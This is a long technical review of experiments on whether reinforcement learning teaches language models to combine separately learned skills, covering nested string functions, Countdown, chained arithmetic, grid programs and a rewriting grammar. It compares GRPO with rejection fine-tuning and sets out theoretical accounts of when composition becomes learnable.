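Sun and colleagues found in *OMEGA* that practising two mathematical skills separately did little for problems that needed both. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suggest that this was because none of the training problems required the model to combine anything. They tested this with operations on short strings of letters, which they could teach one at a time and then nest to any depth. They treated each operation as an atomic skill, one that can't be divided further. Composition means using several of these skills in one problem.

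### Teaching the functions, then hiding them

The researchers wrote 25 short Python functions and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeats and func_14 doubles every character:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| func_16("tiheass") | tiheas |
| func_14("tiheass") | ttiihheeaassss |
| func_14(func_16("tiheass")) | ttiihheeaass |
| func_16(func_14("tiheass")) | tiheas |

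To get the last two right, a model has to know what both names mean and apply the inner function first.

The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed it the definition of one function at a time and collected ten answers to each of 50,000 single-function problems. They kept the correct answers, left out problems that the model always solved, and deleted the definitions from the prompts. Fine-tuning on the remaining examples, about 116,000, taught the model to recall each function from its name alone, and it was never shown the definitions again.

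They then split the functions into two groups, one for reinforcement learning and the other for testing. Every nested test problem therefore combined functions that the model had learned individually but never practised together. They trained the model with GRPO for about 600 steps, using a binary reward, 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

The split isn't perfectly clean, because three pairs of functions do the same thing under different names: two repeat a string, two rotate it and two interleave it with another. If a pair fell on both sides of the split, the model practised combining an operation that later counted as unseen. Most of the functions have no duplicate, though.

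### Single functions, nested functions and imitation

Three kinds of further training, all starting from the same fine-tuned model, gave very different results on the unseen combinations:

| Further training | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-level problems | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two-level problems | 15% | Never above 2.6% |

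Training on a mixture of single- and two-level problems worked about as well as training on two-level problems alone. In both cases, accuracy rose from about 5% to around 30% on three-level problems and from 1% to 15% on four-level problems, although the model had never trained on anything deeper than two levels.

Training on single functions made the model about 90% accurate on them. At that rate, applying two functions in turn would have solved about 81% of the two-level problems. The second function is often harder because its input string is longer, but that can't explain most of the shortfall from 81%, since the model trained on nesting solved 64% of the same problems. Wu and colleagues had suggested that more reliable steps might account for ProRL's lasting gains on puzzles, but more reliable steps were not enough in this experiment.

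The failure of rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is more surprising because RFT used the same two-level problems. The researchers ran it for six rounds and generated new answers from the latest model each time, so stale samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

One possibility is that many of the correct answers used in RFT overlooked a function. Some of the functions often leave a string unchanged. For instance, removing non-letters or adjacent repeats does nothing to "htoek". A model that overlooks such a function still gets the right answer, and RFT trains it to do the same again. GRPO also rewards this shortcut, but penalises it on problems where it gives a wrong answer.

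### More attempts at deeper nesting

Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k on 256 problems at each depth, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. On one- and two-level problems, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as the sharpening view predicts. But from three levels upwards, the gap widened. At five levels, it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. The model trained only on single functions stayed close to the starting model at almost every depth.

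The researchers call the widening gap clear evidence of a new skill, but pure sharpening can produce one too. Suppose that a starting model solves every problem in a set 0.05% of the time and training raises this to 0.5%:

| Attempts | Before training | After training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.45 points |
| 256 | 12% | 72% | 60 points |
| 8,192 | 98% | 100% | 2 points |

The gap widens over many attempts before it closes, so at five levels, 1,024 attempts may have been too few for it to start closing. Yuan and colleagues chose that budget as large but still practical. However, Wu and colleagues drew eight times as many samples for some of the ProRL puzzles, and drawing that many here would help show whether the gap eventually closes.

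The starting model also scored above zero, with 5% at three levels of nesting and 1% at four, which is well within the range that training can amplify. However, these averages might come from a few easy problems, or from lucky answers that ignored a function which happened to change nothing. Reading the starting model's correct answers would show whether it ever worked through the nesting properly.

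The starting model must have got some two-level answers right, because GRPO with a binary reward can't learn if every answer is wrong. At the 15% success rate that RFT reached, 93% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one correct answer. So reinforcement learning had some successful nesting to build on. The more impressive result is that practice on two levels carried over to unseen functions and deeper nesting.

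### What mixed benchmarks can hide

Yue and colleagues found no such learning in mathematics and code. Yuan and colleagues offer two reasons why this could happen even if the string result is right. Ordinary benchmarks mix problems that need different skills, so an improvement in one skill can disappear in the average. The training problems also may not require new skills, because the model can already solve them with enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting impression that the model learned nothing new the "reranking illusion".

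To illustrate the first reason, suppose that a tenth of a benchmark's problems require nesting and training raises pass@k on them by 25 points. The overall score rises by only 2.5 points, and a 3-point loss on the other problems would more than cancel that gain.

But averaging can't explain all of the earlier results. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL with its starting model question by question, which would have revealed gains hidden by averaging, and still found more losses than gains. The base models also still had problems left to learn from. In Yue and colleagues' training run, the base model failed all 256 attempts at 31% of the Omni-MATH test problems, and further training didn't reduce that share.

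The point about incentives is better supported. Reinforcement learning on single functions produced almost no composition, even though the same model could learn it from two-level problems. A null result on a benchmark may therefore reflect the choice of training problems more than the limits of reinforcement learning. To apply this to mathematics, though, researchers would have to identify the missing skill and show that training on problems that need it helps.

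### From strings to Countdown

Yuan and colleagues used the number game Countdown to test whether composition learned on strings would help elsewhere. One problem, for example, is to make 99 from 95, 14 and 18, which 95 + 18 − 14 solves. None of the models had reinforcement learning on Countdown, but three of them had fine-tuning on its basic skills:

| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning on strings | Countdown with three numbers |
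|---|---|---|
| Strings only | Single and two-level | About 0% |
| Strings and Countdown | None | 17% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions | 20% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single and two-level | 35% |

With four numbers, the last model reached about 6%, while the others were near zero. The researchers conclude that composition transfers to a new task, provided the model already has the atomic skills for it.

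The preprint's abstract said that the model had never trained on compositional Countdown problems. The abstract of the version that Yuan and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, makes the slightly narrower claim that the model had never trained on them with reinforcement learning. The difference matters because even the smallest Countdown problem involves choosing an operation and applying it to two numbers.

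The improvement on Countdown may also have come from a habit of working for longer and correcting mistakes, rather than from learning composition. This habit would help because solving Countdown mostly means trying combinations and checking them. The model trained on single functions controls for the general effects of reinforcement learning, but its problems rarely rewarded this habit. Comparing the lengths of the Countdown answers, or giving every model the same number of tokens, would help separate the two explanations.

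Fine-tuning on Countdown may have been necessary partly because it taught the model the answer format. Llama could surely add and subtract before this training, yet the model fine-tuned only on strings failed completely at Countdown. The string problems require an answer in JSON, a structured text format, while Countdown requires tags.

### How the mistakes changed

The researchers had another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, sort the answers to three-level problems by type of error. Before training on nesting, the model ignored the composition in more than half of the answers, for instance by working out one function and stopping. In more than 35%, it misread how the functions fitted together. Neither RFT on two-level problems nor reinforcement learning on single functions changed this pattern much.

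After reinforcement learning on two-level problems, no answers ignored the composition and 28.1% were correct. The most common mistake, at 55%, was now an error within a single function. This category includes only answers that handled the nesting correctly, so earlier models may have made just as many of these errors uncounted. Even so, the shift in mistakes is better evidence of a change in method than the accuracy scores alone.

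One problem is to evaluate func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))), which removes the vowels, doubles each remaining letter and alternates lower and upper case to give "hHtTkK". The starting model considered only one function and recalled incorrectly what it did. The model trained on single functions applied two of the three. The model trained on nesting had learned to follow the structure, though not very efficiently. It first doubled the letters of the original string, identified that it should have removed the vowels, and went back several times before reaching the right answer.

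### Did the model already know how to nest functions?

Llama had been trained on a great deal of code before the experiment, and nested function calls are common in code, so it had probably already learned to apply the inner function first. On this view, reinforcement learning only taught it to use this rule with 25 newly memorised function names.

The first stage of training may have created part of the problem. The model was trained on about 116,000 examples in which the right response was to apply one function and stop. Such training would encourage it to overlook the second function, which was its most common mistake. Reinforcement learning on nested calls may therefore have restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. A simple check would be to give the original Llama nested problems with the function definitions included. If it solved most of them, the later training mainly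 taught it to do from memory what it could already do from a description.

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by combining existing abilities, so applying a familiar rule to familiar functions can count. The unseen functions support this reading, because the model can't have memorised the combinations. But the experiment can't show that the idea of composition was new to Llama, because the researchers didn't control its pretraining. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) studies the question with a known pretraining distribution. The result also doesn't hold everywhere. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning failed to teach composition unless the fine-tuning data already contained some composed examples.

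### Less artificial tasks

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that string functions may not capture real reasoning, where skills are harder to separate. Other experiments show a similar pattern on more familiar material.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this with data structures, such as lists that the model updates by inserting and deleting items. They trained on small inputs and tested on larger ones. Training on single operations improved those operations but did little for sequences of them, while training on sequences improved both. This held for three models, including the Llama model from the string experiment, and a small trial with requests that need several software tools gave a similar result. They also fine-tuned a model on correct worked solutions generated by a program. It did well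 on inputs of the size it had trained on but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. Imitation therefore did worse on larger inputs even without the flawed examples that RFT might have collected.

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school arithmetic questions so that each answer supplied a number for the next question. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8% of the single questions, so it should have solved 68.5% of pairs if errors were independent, but it solved only 35.1%. Reinforcement learning on single questions raised accuracy on pairs only to 39.4%, while training on single questions and then on pairs raised it to 56.2%. Extending the training step by step to chains of five raised accuracy on those chains from 3.6% to 9.8%, but training only on the longest chains gave no improvement. Motwani and colleagues report that the advantage over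 other training methods persisted with up to 128 attempts.

### Composition-RL in competition mathematics

In February 2026, *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues) applied the idea to a standard set of 12,000 mathematics problems. *R-Horizon* (2025) had already reported gains on AIME from training on linked problems. Xu and colleagues also had a practical motive, because after 50 steps of ordinary training, their 4-billion-parameter model was solving more than half of the problems in all eight rollouts and could no longer learn from them.

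They used a language model to join the problems in pairs:

1. The first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer, 7, becomes X.
2. The second asks the model to simplify 2((5p + 1) − 2p·4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6p − 9). The first 1 becomes Y.
3. A linking sentence adds that Y is 6 less than X.

The final answer is still 16p − 31, so the usual checker works, but the model now has to solve the first problem to find a number in the second. This produced about 199,000 pairs. The researchers trained four Qwen3 base models on them and compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on the single problems, using the same number of updates. The table gives averages over four competition benchmarks, where "several attempts" means between 4 and 32, depending on the benchmark:

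| Model size | One attempt, single problems | One attempt, pairs | Several attempts, single problems | Several attempts, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.2% | 38.0% | 45.1% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 23.9% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| 14 billion | 25.7% | 31.8% | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| 30 billion | 15.5% | 29.8% | 52.3% | 54.8% |

Xu and colleagues take the higher pass@k as a sign that composition widens the range of problems a model can solve. But they compare against ordinary reinforcement learning, which can lower pass@k, rather than against the starting models. The pairs may have prevented losses rather than added anything. The largest model's results look especially like sharpening, since its accuracy nearly doubled while its pass@k rose by only 2.5 points.

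The link between the problems seems to matter. With only 12,000 linked pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model still averaged 18.8%. When the researchers placed two problems side by side without linking them, the average fell to 12.4%, below ordinary training. When they linked the problems but gave the model the intermediate value, the average was 16.4%, about the same as ordinary training. But linked pairs are also harder than single problems, so some of the benefit may come from giving GRPO more problems that the model solves only sometimes.

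Training on pairs also improved accuracy on chains of three, as it had with strings. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on these chains after training on pairs, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. The gain is large, but 40.3% is already far above the near-zero scores that made the string problems interesting.

The researchers also examined 40 cases in which a model could solve both problems separately but failed the pair. In 22 of them, it went wrong at the link. After training on pairs, 13 errors remained, 7 of them at the link. Some improvement was likely even without training, because the researchers had selected cases that the first model got wrong, and it would have solved a few on a second try. The link accounted for about the same share of errors as before, 54% compared with 55%. In the string experiment, the errors shifted from composition to single functions, but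 here every kind of error fell by a similar proportion.

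## Experiments in which reinforcement learning did not learn to combine skills

Yuan and colleagues found that a model could learn to nest string functions by training on nested problems. In two experiments from 2026, however, models that had the separate skills gained nothing from training on problems that combined them unless their fine-tuning data had already included combined examples.

### Arithmetic with relabelled numbers

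*Select and Improve* describes the first experiment. To control which methods of reasoning the model knew, the researchers used an arithmetic with only the numbers 0 to 10, which wraps from 10 back to 0, so that 7 + 5 = 1. They also renamed the numbers at random in each problem.

For example, suppose that 1 is called e4, 3 is called e8 and 10 is called e7. Adding e8 to an unknown number and then adding e4 gives e8. There are two ways to find the number:

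- Forward: write the steps in order as an equation, x + 3 + 1 = 3, and solve it.
- Backward: start from the result and undo the steps. 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 − 3 = −1, which wraps around to 10.

Both give e7. The backward method suits "inversion" problems like this one, while the forward method suits "evaluation" problems, where the starting number is given and the goal is to find the result.

The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with two to five steps. One copy saw only forward solutions, one only backward solutions and one an equal mixture. All three scored about 80% on new problems of that length. The researchers then trained them with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps:

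| Methods taught | Inversion, before and after | Evaluation, before and after | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 10.7% → 11.0% | 97.1% → 99.3% | 58.3% |
| Backward | 38.9% → 96.0% | 11.9% → 11.6% | 50.8% |
| Both | 27.1% → 94.1% | 64.3% → 97.1% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both methods initially chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it learned which method suited which problem. This is close to what the sharpening view predicts, since the model already used the right method about half the time. The backward model also became much better at the method it could already use. Its gain on inversion problems is what we would expect if each step's reliability rose from about 88% to 99.5%.

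Neither of the other models discovered the missing method, even though this would have nearly doubled its reward. However, the reward gave them little guidance. With eleven possible answers, guessing succeeds 9% of the time, and these models scored only 11% to 12% on the problems that didn't suit their method. At the guessing rate, 53% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one correct guess, and GRPO would reinforce whatever reasoning came before it.

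### Chains that the model could not learn from scratch

The researchers then linked several problems so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. They fine-tuned one model on ordinary problems and chains of two problems, and another on ordinary problems only. They then trained both models with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems.

The model that had seen two-part chains improved substantially on the longer ones. The other model didn't improve at all, although it could solve the individual parts. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition to longer chains but "does not learn composition from scratch".

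*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* reports a similar failure on a different task. The model sees three pairs of coloured grids and must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, using a set of 119 operations such as rotating and recolouring. After fine-tuning on single operations only, Qwen3-8B solved none of 500 tasks that needed two levels of operations, with 512 attempts at each. After GRPO on tasks with one to five levels, its pass@64 on the two-level tasks was still 1% or less.

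Adding 100 two-level examples to the fine-tuning data raised pass@64 to about 18%. Applying GRPO to one of the resulting models raised pass@64 by 2.1 percentage points but made no detectable difference to pass@512. It also did not improve performance on three-level tasks, even when the researchers trained on those alone. In this setting, unlike in the arithmetic experiment, reinforcement learning did not extend composition to greater depth, even though the starting model had already trained on two-level examples.

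The fine-tuning examples helped only if they required composition. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can learn a single operation instead. When the example programs had shortcuts like this, pass@64 stayed below 1%. When the programs had no shortcut but the grids shown often happened to fit a simpler program, pass@64 reached only 6.9%.

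### Why the string experiment might have turned out differently

The string experiment also had no composed examples in its fine-tuning data, yet it succeeded. Its setup differed from the other two in several ways:

| | String functions | Relabelled arithmetic | Grid programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
| Composed training problems | Two levels | Three to five parts | Two to five levels |
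| Rollouts per problem | 16 | 8 | 64 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Chance of guessing an answer | Usually tiny | 9% | Tiny |
| Learned composition | Yes | No | No |

The arithmetic experiment used a smaller model, which might explain its result, but nobody has repeated it with a larger one. Size can't explain the grid result, because the grid and string experiments used models of about the same size. Smaller models also don't always benefit less from training on composed problems. When Xu and colleagues trained on pairs of mathematics problems, accuracy on chains of three rose by 29 percentage points in their 4-billion-parameter model and by 10 in their 14-billion-parameter model.

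The arithmetic experiment also used LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter. This might limit what a model can learn, but reinforcement learning failed to teach composition in the grid experiment even though the researchers trained every parameter. In the grid experiment, adapters also learned composition from fine-tuning examples about as well as full training did. The researchers who ran the arithmetic experiment didn't repeat their composition test without an adapter.

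The arithmetic runs used only 1,024 problems, compared with 50,000 in the string experiment. If the reported batch size of 32 counts problems, the arithmetic model saw each one about 16 to 31 times. This repetition could have encouraged it to memorise answers instead of learning to chain the parts. Training length probably doesn't explain the difference, since the arithmetic runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, compared with about 600 for strings.

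The KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from its starting behaviour. Its weight in the arithmetic experiment was 500 times the one NVIDIA used for ProRL. The researchers tried a different weight only in the experiment on forward and backward reasoning, where they doubled it. In the grid experiment, varying the penalty didn't change the overall result. A strong penalty may therefore have contributed to the arithmetic failure, but removing it might not be enough for the model to learn to combine skills.

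The difficulty of the composed problems seems a more likely cause. Yuan and colleagues started with problems that combined two functions, while the arithmetic model went straight from single problems to chains of at least three parts. Motwani and colleagues found that training only on the longest chains gave no improvement, but lengthening the chains gradually improved results. Starting reinforcement learning on two-part chains would test this explanation for the arithmetic model. The grid experiment included two-level tasks, but its starting model had failed all 256,000 attempts at such tasks, so GRPO had almost no successful attempts to reinforce.

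The models were also fine-tuned on different kinds of answers. Llama learned the string functions from varied reasoning it had written itself. The arithmetic model made up to 20 passes through 2,048 solutions written to a fixed template, which may have given it a strong tendency to solve one problem and stop. Running reinforcement learning on the original Qwen model, without this fine-tuning, would test whether that tendency kept it from learning to combine skills.

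Another explanation, from the grid researchers, is that pretraining had already exposed models to the skills used in the experiments with positive results, whereas their own model had no ability in the grid language before fine-tuning. This is plausible for the nested string functions, which resemble ordinary code, but less convincing for the arithmetic chains, which state in plain English that the answer to one part goes into the next. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests more generally that success may depend on which component skills a model has and what prevents it from combining them.

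### Which combinations are hardest

Counting the skills in a problem is not enough to judge how hard they are to combine. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, showed this with Countdown, treating each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division as an atomic skill. With four numbers, every solution uses three operations, but the expression can have different shapes:

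- Balanced: (A + B) ÷ (C − D)
- Left-heavy: (A × B − C) ÷ D
- Right-heavy: A ÷ (B − C ÷ D)

Ordinary Countdown generators produce far more simple sums than complicated expressions. For example, they can generate a puzzle with the solution A + B + C + D in 120 ways, but the right-heavy expression above in only one. Park and colleagues therefore chose the expression first, then found numbers to fit it. They used GRPO to train three sizes of Qwen2.5 on puzzles with three or four numbers.

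The models mastered balanced expressions first. The table shows how often a final answer was correct when it had a given shape:

| Last operation and shape | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division, balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division, left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division, right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |
| Subtraction, balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction, left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
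| Subtraction, right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |

Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty of right-heavy expressions to a "lookahead bottleneck". A model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to "A ÷" before it has written the complicated part that follows. Fine-tuning on solutions produced a different order of learning, which suggests that the puzzles aren't the only cause of the difficulty.

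The paper's figures suggest that this bottleneck is not the fundamental barrier the paper calls it. For division, the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy expressions falls from 16 percentage points in the smallest model to 1 and 3 points in the larger ones. For subtraction, the largest model does slightly better on right-heavy expressions. A model can also work out the bracketed part in its reasoning before it writes the final expression. The advantage of balanced expressions is more consistent across model sizes.

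Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes computer-checked proofs. Right-heavy proofs made up 35% of its fine-tuning data and 29% of the proofs it wrote for the same problems after reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence because the researchers had no copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning could have caused the shift.

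The Countdown models did learn some combinations that were missing from their training. In one test, the researchers removed every puzzle based on A ÷ B + C, including the four-number versions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these expressions, starting with the shortest. Before training, it could write them but very rarely did so for the right puzzle, even with 512 times the sampling budget used in training. Since it occasionally succeeded before training, and every Countdown puzzle rewards combining operations, the model may have been extending a skill it already had. But the result does show that a model of this size can combine operations in patterns it hasn't practised.

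### Practising the parts separately

In both failures described so far, the models trained on composed problems. Training only on the parts is usually even less promising, as He and colleagues found with data structures. They compared it with training on whole problems for three kinds of composition: repeating one operation, switching between operations, and splitting a problem into branches whose results the model has to merge.

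The difference between the approaches was clearer in the switching task, which alternated between inserting and deleting items. As the number of switches increased, a model trained on single operations did little better than one with no extra training. The difference was largest in the merging task, which was to build a segment tree by repeatedly splitting a list in half, summarising the pieces and combining the summaries. All the models could do the individual steps almost perfectly. On whole trees, the model trained on separate steps soon scored near zero as the lists grew longer. The model trained on whole trees did much better, although its scores also fell.

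Both models received the same number of updates, but the model trained on composed problems had more practice because each problem contains several operations. That extra practice can't explain the segment-tree result, because the steps were already easy. Training lasted only 30 updates, so models that start with some ability can learn to compose skills quickly.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the chance of failing a chain of T steps:

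$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is the error rate on single operations, and C_T measures how poorly the single-operation problems cover the situations that arise in a chain. If the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake, C_T is at least T. For example, suppose a model can insert an item into any list except one with 19 items. It will be right 95% of the time on lists of 0 to 19 items but fail every time it has to build a list of 20.

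The same asymmetry may appear in fine-tuning. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models fine-tuned on solutions that combined two or three skills generalised better than models fine-tuned on single skills, even to single-skill problems.

### A theory of when composition is learnable

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) examines why a model might fail to learn from composed problems, which the bound doesn't explain. The paper uses a simplified model that already has every skill it needs and only has to choose the right one at each step.

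According to the theory, success depends on the "task-advantage ratio". This compares how likely the final answer is to be correct if the model chooses a particular skill at a particular step with how likely it is if the model chooses anything else:

$$\rho_{s,j} = \frac{P(V=1 \mid A_{s,j})}{P(V=1 \mid \text{not } A_{s,j})}$$

V = 1 means that the checker accepts the answer, and A_{s,j} means that the model chooses skill j at step s. On average, one update changes the score for that choice in proportion to

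$$P(A_{s,j} \mid V=1)\,\big(1-P(A_{s,j})\big)\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho_{s,j}}\right)$$

Training therefore encourages choices with a ratio above 1 and discourages those with a ratio below 1. Barzilai and colleagues prove that if every correct choice keeps a ratio of at least 1 + α during training, and every wrong choice stays below 1, the model will learn the whole chain with high probability. Their upper bound on the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. It is also higher when α is smaller or when the correct choices are rarer at the start.

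A poor starting model can make the right choice look wrong. In one example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model adds two digits. The checker always accepts 1, 1, but it accepts 2, 2 only when the prompt is 1. If the model chooses 1 at each step with probability p, a first choice of 1 succeeds with probability p and a first choice of 2 with probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for choosing 1 is

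$$\rho = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

This is above 1 only if p is more than a third. Below that, training leads the model to write 2, 2 every time, and it gets stuck at 50% accuracy.

The ratio can also be too close to 1 for training to make much progress. Barzilai and colleagues give the example of a task where the model must work out which of d hidden bits affect an answer. Any wrong combination gives the right answer half the time, so one correct choice helps only if all the others are correct too. If the model starts by choosing at random, α is 1/2^(d−1), or about one in 524,000 for 20 bits.

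The arithmetic chains may have a milder version of this problem, because the model still has a 9% chance of guessing the answer after a mistake anywhere in the chain. Suppose a chain needs four correct choices and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. The ratio for a correct first choice is only about 1.08. If guessing worked one time in 1,000, as it might for strings, the ratio would be about 9. So the theory could explain why the string model learned and the arithmetic model didn't, although nobody has measured the ratio in either experiment.

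The grid result is harder to explain this way. An incorrect program almost never passes the tests, so correct choices should have a large advantage. But the theory assumes that the model keeps sampling until it finds a correct answer, and it ignores the failed samples. Judging by the 256,000 failed attempts, probably fewer than one in 1,300 groups of 64 rollouts would contain a correct two-level program, so training would rarely benefit from the ratio even if it is favourable.

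The theory also leaves out the KL penalty, so it can't show whether the penalty was responsible for the arithmetic failure. Barzilai and colleagues leave open how to measure the ratio in real language models. For the arithmetic chains, researchers could give the starting model either a correct or an incorrect solution to the first part, then compare how often it reaches the right final answer in each case. Doing this before training, on both the string and arithmetic problems, would test whether the ratio predicts which model will learn.

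## A rewriting system in which every step can be checked

The composition experiments above used pretrained models, so nobody could rule out that the training text already contained the skill. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar. They generated all of the training data, so they know what it contains, and a program can check every step the model writes. They released the study in July 2026 and have since revised and renamed it.

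### Words that grow and shrink

The grammar has 20 letters. Each letter can turn into one, two or three different strings of two to six letters, and no string belongs to more than one letter. In one version, q can become nd, s can become iq and a can become qs. The model can take two kinds of step:

- An expansion replaces a letter with one of its strings. Expanding the q in qs gives nds.
- A contraction does the reverse. Contracting the nd in ndiq gives qiq.

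The model is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and is about a hundredth the size of Qwen3-4B. In pretraining, it learned to predict random chains of 5 to 50 steps. Each step was a single expansion or contraction, and the chains had no goal.

The researchers then took a letter, expanded it several times and used reinforcement learning to train the model to get back to the original letter. For example, a can become qs, then nds, then ndiq. The way back is ndiq → qiq → qs → a. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it followed the format and ended with the right letter, and 0 otherwise.

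### Solutions that are too long to write

The model could write at most 256 tokens, and each line of an answer spells out the whole word before and after the step. The researchers sorted problems into five groups by how far the shortest solution made of single steps exceeds this limit. They gave the starting model up to 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per group:

| Group | Steps over the limit | Solved in 64 attempts | Solved in 256 | Solved in 1,024 |
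|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The starting model solved 14 of the 80 problems (17.5%) and none in the two hardest groups. After GRPO training on problems from groups 1 to 3, the model could solve problems in groups 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) improved faster at first but then levelled off. GRPO overtook it, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems.

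The starting model failed all 32,768 attempts in the two hardest groups, so its average success rate there is below about 0.01%, at 95% confidence. This limit is tighter than the one for the Manufactoria puzzles. But the 16 problems tested from group 4 are a small sample. Even if the starting model could solve 17% of all group 4 problems within 1,024 attempts, a sample of 16 would include none of the solvable ones about one time in 20.

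The sampling settings may also have hidden some of the starting model's ability. During training, the researchers sampled each token from only the five most likely. If they tested the starting model the same way, it could not have produced any solution that required a token ranked sixth or lower.

The starting model failed six problems in group 1, where a full solution fits, so length wasn't its only difficulty. Pretraining had taught it to make legal moves at random, including expansions that lead away from the goal. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning to contract consistently.

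### From single steps to merged ones

To solve the longer problems, the model has to do more than one step per line. Abdulsalam and colleagues sorted the contractions in its answers into four kinds:

| Kind | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Single | nd → q | Applies one rule |
| Macro | qiq → a | Merges successive steps, skipping qs |
| Parallel | ndiq → qs | Merges two independent steps |
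| Spurious | iq → a | Matches no sequence of rules |

At first, successful answers consisted mostly of single contractions, and the model got better at using them. Macros began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook single contractions around iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions appeared later and grew steadily.

The model also came to reuse the macros it found. Its discovery of new macros peaked around iteration 10,000, and by the end of training most of the macros it wrote had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. The model trained with RFT found fewer macros and reused them less.

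The pretraining data contained no merged steps, so the model couldn't have copied them from there. But it may have occasionally produced them before reinforcement learning. The starting model solved four problems in groups 2 and 3, where even the shortest solution written one step at a time exceeds the length limit. If the same limit applied when the starting model was tested, each of those four answers must have included a shortcut, valid or not.

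Rare shortcuts could also explain the zeros in the hardest groups. Suppose the starting model makes a valid merge once in every 100 opportunities. It would solve a problem that needs one merge often enough to learn from it, but a problem that needs four would take about 100 million attempts. Training on the easier problems could make merges common, and the model would then be able to solve the harder ones too. In that case, it would be combining steps it could already take into a new solution. The researchers could check this without sampling by calculating the probability the starting model gives each macro it later learned.

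### Why failed attempts help

Under GRPO, valid merges increased while spurious steps stayed rare. RFT also produced many merged steps, but a large share of them were spurious throughout training. GRPO's additional valid shortcuts therefore did not come simply from trying more shortcuts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by looking at how each method treats a feature of an answer, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose that n of the G rollouts for a problem succeed, and that the feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. With a binary reward, GRPO gives each success and each failure the advantages

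$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{n}{G-n}}$$

Let f⁺ = k⁺/n be the feature's frequency among successes and f⁻ = k⁻/(G − n) its frequency among failures. The advantages of all the rollouts that contain the feature then add up to

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\,\big(f^+ - f^-\big)$$

GRPO therefore encourages features that are more common in successes and discourages those that are more common in failures.

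The researchers used groups of four rollouts. Suppose two succeed, and a spurious step appears in one success and both failures. The formula gives the step 2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1, so GRPO makes it less likely. A macro that appears in both successes and neither failure gets 2 × (1 − 0) = +2. RFT discards the failures and trains on both successes, including the one with the spurious step.

Before this experiment, *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) had reported that training only on a model's correct answers often makes the model rely more on spurious steps, and that incorrect answers can help it unlearn them.

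The formula is still only a partial explanation. It leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and the researchers show that RFT and GRPO push the model in the same direction when samples are unlimited and updates are very small. This is because imitating a habit at the rate it already occurs doesn't make it more common, and imitating successes makes a step rarer if it is rarer in successes than in answers overall. The proposed difference between RFT and GRPO therefore depends on small samples and repeated imitation, which can turn accidental features of a few answers into habits.

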